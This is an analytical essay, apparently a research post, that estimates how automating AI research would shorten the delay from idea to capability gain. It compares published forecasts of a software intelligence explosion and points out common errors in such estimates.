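Leaving training compute aside, a company could progress at 1.9 times the old pace for a year in several ways, and METR's index would look the same in each case. The company might have had 1.9 times as many ideas with no change in the delay, ideas at the old rate while the delay fell by about 11 months, or 30% more ideas while the delay fell by five and a half months.

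The pace in the following year would show which of the three cases had occurred. Once the delay stops falling, the pace stays at 1.9 in the first case, returns to 1 in the second and settles at 1.3 in the third. A delay of about a year can't fall by 11 months twice, so a second year at double the pace would be good evidence that the company was producing more or better ideas.

Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from late February 2026. In the earlier example of 100-day runs, a pretraining idea takes about five months to reach a model even when agents do everything else instantly. At that pace, new pretraining ideas that came from using Mythos could hardly have affected the index before late July. dprkay also expects a fairly long delay before a model's availability shows up in later results. Any effect of AI on the index before late July must have come from earlier models,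 or from quicker routes such as post-training and better software around a finished model.

To measure the delay, a company would have to follow individual ideas. For each one, it would record the dates of the first written description, the first small test, each scale-up experiment, the decision to put the idea in a frontier recipe, and the start and end of the run that used it. At every stage, it would note whether a person or an agent did the work and how long the idea waited for a decision, for chips and for a run to finish. It would also record each idea's measured multiplier, so that many quick, tiny improvements did not hide a slow, important one.

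The record has to begin when each idea begins and include ideas that fail. If an analyst looked in December 2026 only at successful ideas from that July onwards, every delay would be under six months, because slower ideas would not have finished yet. The median delay would appear to have fallen sharply even if nothing had changed. Medical researchers have the same problem in trials that end while some patients are still alive, and their standard methods would work here. The analyst would count an unfinished idea as having taken at least as long as it has so far, and compare groups of ideas that started in the same quarter.

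Most companies probably already have much of this information in their experiment logs, code histories and planning documents. They could publish the median time for each stage without describing any methods, so the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions would not apply. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Evaluators with that access could check the medians against a random sample of ideas.

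## A worked estimate of the delay before and after automation

Until a company publishes dated records of individual ideas, outsiders can only estimate how much automation would shorten the idea-to-gain delay. The simplest method divides the delay into human work, which covers thinking, coding, reviewing and deciding, and machine time, which covers training runs and waiting for chips. Faster research labour shortens only the human work, so

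delay = human work / speed-up of labour + machine time

Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the delay is 12 months, half of it human work and half machine time. If research labour becomes ten times faster, the human work takes 0.6 months and the delay falls to 6.6 months. Unlimited labour would bring it down to 6 months, which saves only another 18 days. If labour is ten times faster and machine time also falls to 2 months, the delay is 2.6 months.

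The table divides these totals among the stages. The figures are again invented. They assume three-month frontier runs, so an idea waits an average of six weeks for the next run to start and another three months for it to finish.

| Stage | Human work, before → after (months) | Machine time, before → after (months) |
|---|---|---|
| First small tests | 1.5 → 0.15 | 0.5 → 0.1 |
| Scale-up experiments | 2.5 → 0.25 | 1 → 0.4 |
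| Getting into a frontier run | 1.5 → 0.15 | 1.5 → 0.5 |
| The run itself | 0.5 → 0.05 | 3 → 1 |
| Total | 6 → 0.6 | 6 → 2 |

### The change behind each cut

The time savings on the small tests are the easiest to believe. Agents already write most of the code at Anthropic and can restart a crashed run at night, so six weeks of human work could plausibly shrink to four or five days. To cut the machine time from 15 days to 3, the company would have to stop weak runs early, run more tests in parallel, and keep its agents from filling the queue with new jobs.

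Scale-up experiments require more trust in the agents. Human work would shrink from two and a half months to about a week only if agents could interpret odd results and choose the next test almost without help. The agents in InnovationEval were not reliable enough for that. Machine time would fall from a month to 12 days if the company ran the smaller tests at the same time and then needed only one large test of about ten days.

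An idea could get into a frontier run within days only if managers approved changes to the recipe as they came up instead of at scheduled meetings. This reduction in the delay depends more on the company's rules than on its agents. The wait for the next run would fall from six weeks to two simply because the runs were shorter.

A one-month run needs either three times as many chips or a threefold gain in training efficiency that the company uses to shorten the run. The estimate depends most on the assumed length of the run. With labour already ten times faster, shortening only the runs cuts the delay from 6.6 months to 3.6, because the wait for the next run shrinks too. Shortening only the experiments cuts it to 5.6. An idea that works through continued training can avoid both the wait and the new run. If 20 days of further training on an existing model replace them, the delay is about 2.8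 months even with experiments as slow as before, although the company gets only part of the idea's gain.

The starting split is nearly as important. If human work took 9 of the 12 months, making it 10 times faster would cut the delay to 3.9 months. If it took only 3, the same speedup would cut the delay to 9.3 months. Raising the speedup from 10 to 100 times makes little difference in comparison.

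Some human work may also stay at its old pace. If people still spend one of the six months judging results and approving runs, the shortest delay in the example rises from 2.6 months to 3.5. But the calculation assumes a fixed number of steps. A participant in the forum discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* points out that excellent choices of experiments can partly make up for steps that stay slow. Agents that reached an answer in two rounds of tests instead of four would save machine time as well as labour.

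### Faster or more sudden

A shorter delay brings each gain sooner, but it doesn't necessarily make progress look more sudden. Progress is faster if effective compute grows more in a given time, and more sudden if one gain stands out from the trend around it.

Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year and a single idea adds another tenfold. If growth is measured in powers of ten, so that gains add up instead of multiplying, then

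pace relative to trend = 1 + size of the idea / (yearly trend × years over which the gain arrives)

This estimate assumes that the trend is one power of ten a year and that a new idea adds one more power of ten. If the idea's gain arrives evenly over a year, progress that year is twice as fast as the trend. If the gain arrives over three months and the trend stays the same, progress during those months is five times as fast as the trend. If automation also quadruples the trend, to four powers of ten a year, progress during those months is only twice as fast as the new trend.

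| Case | Pace relative to the trend | Growth in effective compute over three months |
|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | 1x | 1.8x |
| Gain spread over a year | 2x | 3.2x |
| Gain spread over three months | 5x | 18x |
| Gain spread over three months, trend quadrupled | 2x | 100x |

If the trend quadruples, the idea stands out from it no more than it did when its gain took a year to arrive, but effective compute grows 100-fold in three months. A forecaster who extends the recent trend would make a smaller error than if the trend had stayed the same. A government that needs six months to respond to a new capability would be worse off, because effective compute would grow 1,000-fold in that time, compared with 32-fold at the old trend.

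Automation therefore makes progress more sudden only if it shortens the time each gain takes to arrive by a larger factor than it speeds up the trend. If both change by the same factor, progress follows the same curve in less time. More ideas would also make the curve smoother, since each would contribute a smaller part of the total.

Ord describes how growth might speed up and then settle into a new trend. The growth rate rises while automation shortens each cycle of AI improving AI. Once the cycle time reaches a minimum, growth becomes a steeper but steady exponential if each cycle still multiplies capability by the same factor, and it later flattens as it approaches some limit. If the cycle time fell from 12 months to 2.6 with the same gain per cycle, growth would become about 4.6 times as fast and stay at that rate. The old trend would be a poor guide during the transition, but forecasters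 could extrapolate again afterwards.

### Models of a fully automated laboratory

Published models of a fully automated laboratory leave out most of these stages. They address whether progress would keep accelerating once agents did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. This depends mainly on the returns to research effort, written r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. (This r is unrelated to the one in the production function for compute and labour.) Software "doubles" when its improvement is equivalent to running twice as many agents on the same chips.

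In Eth and Davidson's example for Forethought, where AI researchers each write one paper a month, progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last. If it takes three times as many (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the number of researchers only doubles each time, and progress slows down. The dividing line is twice as many papers, which corresponds to r = 1, and in general

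time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last one

Progress can be fast for a while even below the threshold. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson guess from historical data that r is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a company whose stock of chips no longer grows, a range that includes values on both sides of the threshold.

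Chan, Winter and colleagues, in the September 2026 review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, are more confident that returns are high enough. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The review cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. The 90% interval lies wholly above 1 only for language models, where it runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals reach down to 0.73 and 0.38.

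By the review's calculation, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed it. The first doubling would take 4.5 months, about as long as training efficiency now takes to double, and each later one would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or 17 months, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

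That timing depends on the exponent for research labour as well as on r. Chan and colleagues average the three fields and get an exponent of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Most models use an exponent of at most 1, to allow for duplicated work. With an exponent of 0.6 and the same r, the tenfold rise would take about three years.

The estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) by Ho and Whitfill, who are much more cautious about them. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field. This misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. They also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate. A second method uses the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute spending instead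 of paper counts, and their figures for it imply an r just below 1.

Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for fixed compute cuts the returns to a third, which lowers the range from 1.2–1.9 to roughly 0.4–0.6. The review leaves this adjustment out of its calculation, although it discusses compute separately and calls the evidence mixed.

### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and his co-author Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that such an explosion, driven by software improvements alone, would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They give about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A "year of progress" here means a year of software and compute gains combined at the recent pace, or about a tenfold rise in effective compute, so three years would be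 a 1,000-fold rise. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so software alone would have to make six years of progress at its usual pace to match three years of combined progress.

The estimate starts with a hypothetical company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable agents that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. A simulation then draws random values for four uncertain quantities. The two most important are the initial speed-up of software progress, from 2x to 32x with a median of 8x, and r, from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. The third is how much further software can improve before it reaches its limits, from 6 to 16 powers of ten. The fourth, p, measures how much the pace rises when more agents work in parallel.

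A median software speed-up of 8x would make overall progress four times as fast at fixed compute, matching the quadrupled trend in the example above. The figure rests partly on interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, published as Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The researchers expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck even with 900 times the labour. Their guesses for overall progress ranged from 2x to 20x, with a geometric mean of 5x. A simple formula gives a software speed-up of 15x by multiplying 2.8x from having 30 times as many researchers by 5.5x from each one thinking 30 times as fast. This formula sets no limit on what labour alone can achieve, while the one Davidson examined elsewhere for Forethought stops at about 30x.

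The median for r depends on several judgement calls. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, double it because better training also makes models more capable, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because the company could no longer explore new scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because the easiest gains would be gone by then. Most of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold.

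The adjustment for experiment compute matters most. Davidson and Houlden lower r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, partly because companies have not been able to run more near-frontier experiments in the past either, even as their compute grew. Ho and Whitfill would divide r by three. If Davidson and Houlden did the same and kept their other adjustments, r would be about 0.5.

Their equation shows how much this matters:

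time for the next doubling = 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) × time for the last one

This estimate uses their median p of 0.3 and median initial speed-up of 8x, which shortens the time for software to double from three months to about 11 days. If r stays at 1.2, the company makes three years of overall progress in about six months. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, and the company gets about ten doublings in its first year, which is little more than one year of overall progress at the old pace, despite 900 times the research labour. Growth in compute would add to both results.

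Davidson and Houlden include training time in their estimate of the initial speed-up. In one variant of their simulation, the company also has to shorten its training runs as progress speeds up. This barely changes the results. The chance of ten years of progress in one year is 19% instead of 17%, because shorter runs use up only a small part of the gains. In the median case, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. The company then needs a sixth doubling to halve the length of its runs, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

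Retraining slows progress much more if automation arrives suddenly, as Davidson shows in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If runs still take 100 days when agents take over, the intelligence explosion takes about three times as long, 16 months instead of 5 in his main example. If they take 30 days, it takes about twice as long. A company that automates its research before shortening its runs would face a delay like the 6.6 months above, while one that has already shortened them would face a delay closer to 2.6 months.

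The most recent of these models, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates two kinds of progress that r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that agents can do, and efficiency is the amount of work they do per chip. If only efficiency improves, the company has more and more agents but still waits for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover a growing number of tasks. Each kind of progress has its own returns, and an explosion requires both returns to exceed 1.

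Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval for efficiency from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. An explosion never occurs when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range, but occurs 85% of the time when it is in the fastest fifth. Accurately measuring how quickly companies are cutting the cost of running agents would therefore narrow the forecast more than measuring any other quantity in this model.

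The models differ a good deal in what they assume about the two main sources of machine time.

| Model | Experiment compute | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Returns threshold (Forethought) | Fixed, with r lowered to 0.5–2 to allow for it | Left out of r and discussed as a source of delay |
| Tenfold pace in 1.5 years (Chan and colleagues) | Left out of the calculation | Left out of the calculation |
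| Years of progress in one year (Forethought) | Fixed, with half the weight in research | Included in the initial speed-up; one variant shortens the runs |
| Two kinds of progress (Tadepalli) | Left out; covers only compute for running agents | Left out |

Tadepalli's 49% is therefore the chance of an explosion if neither experiments nor training runs hold it back, and a full estimate would presumably be lower. The models all forecast the pace of progress and don't follow a single idea from its first test to a finished AI model, so a reader has to add those stages to get the delay from idea to gain.

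### Where an estimate is likely to go wrong

Code is the easiest output to count but a poor measure of progress. AI systems write most of Anthropic's code, but in August 2026 they completed only 26% of its R&D work with no more than high-level human supervision, according to a company figure that Chan and colleagues cite. If that 26% took no time and everything else went at its old speed, research would be 1.35 times as fast. Agents also help with the remaining work, so the true speedup is probably higher, but it is still far below what the share of code would suggest.

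Counting agents as extra staff leads to a similar mistake. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level agents cost no more to run than today's models. For a company with 4,000 researchers, that is 5,000 times the workforce. With Davidson and Houlden's median p of 0.3, this larger workforce would make software progress only about 13 times as fast, because the agents would duplicate work and share the same experiment compute.

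Applying one tenfold speed-up to every stage would cut the 12-month delay to 1.2 months instead of 6.6. A less obvious error is to use an average speed-up when the true one is uncertain. Suppose labour is equally likely to become 2 or 18 times faster, an average of ten. The six months of human work would then take either 3 months or 10 days. The expected time is about 1.7 months, not 0.6, because the slow outcome adds more to it than the fast one takes away.

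Gains that look separate often overlap. When the five interviewed researchers estimated each source of speed-up on its own, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, the combined result had a geometric mean of 14x, almost three times their direct guess of 5x. The higher figure may be partly right, since people can forget sources of improvement when they guess a total. But combining the estimates can count the same saving twice, because an experiment that an agent never runs can't also benefit from fewer bugs.

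Davidson and Houlden's initial speed-up of 8x already accounts for training time, so deducting months for training runs would count that time twice and underestimate the pace of progress.

Their 8x figure compares a fully automated company with the period from 2020 to 2024. If a company's pace of overall progress has already doubled, as METR's measurements suggest for Anthropic, reaching four times the 2020 to 2024 pace would take only one more doubling.
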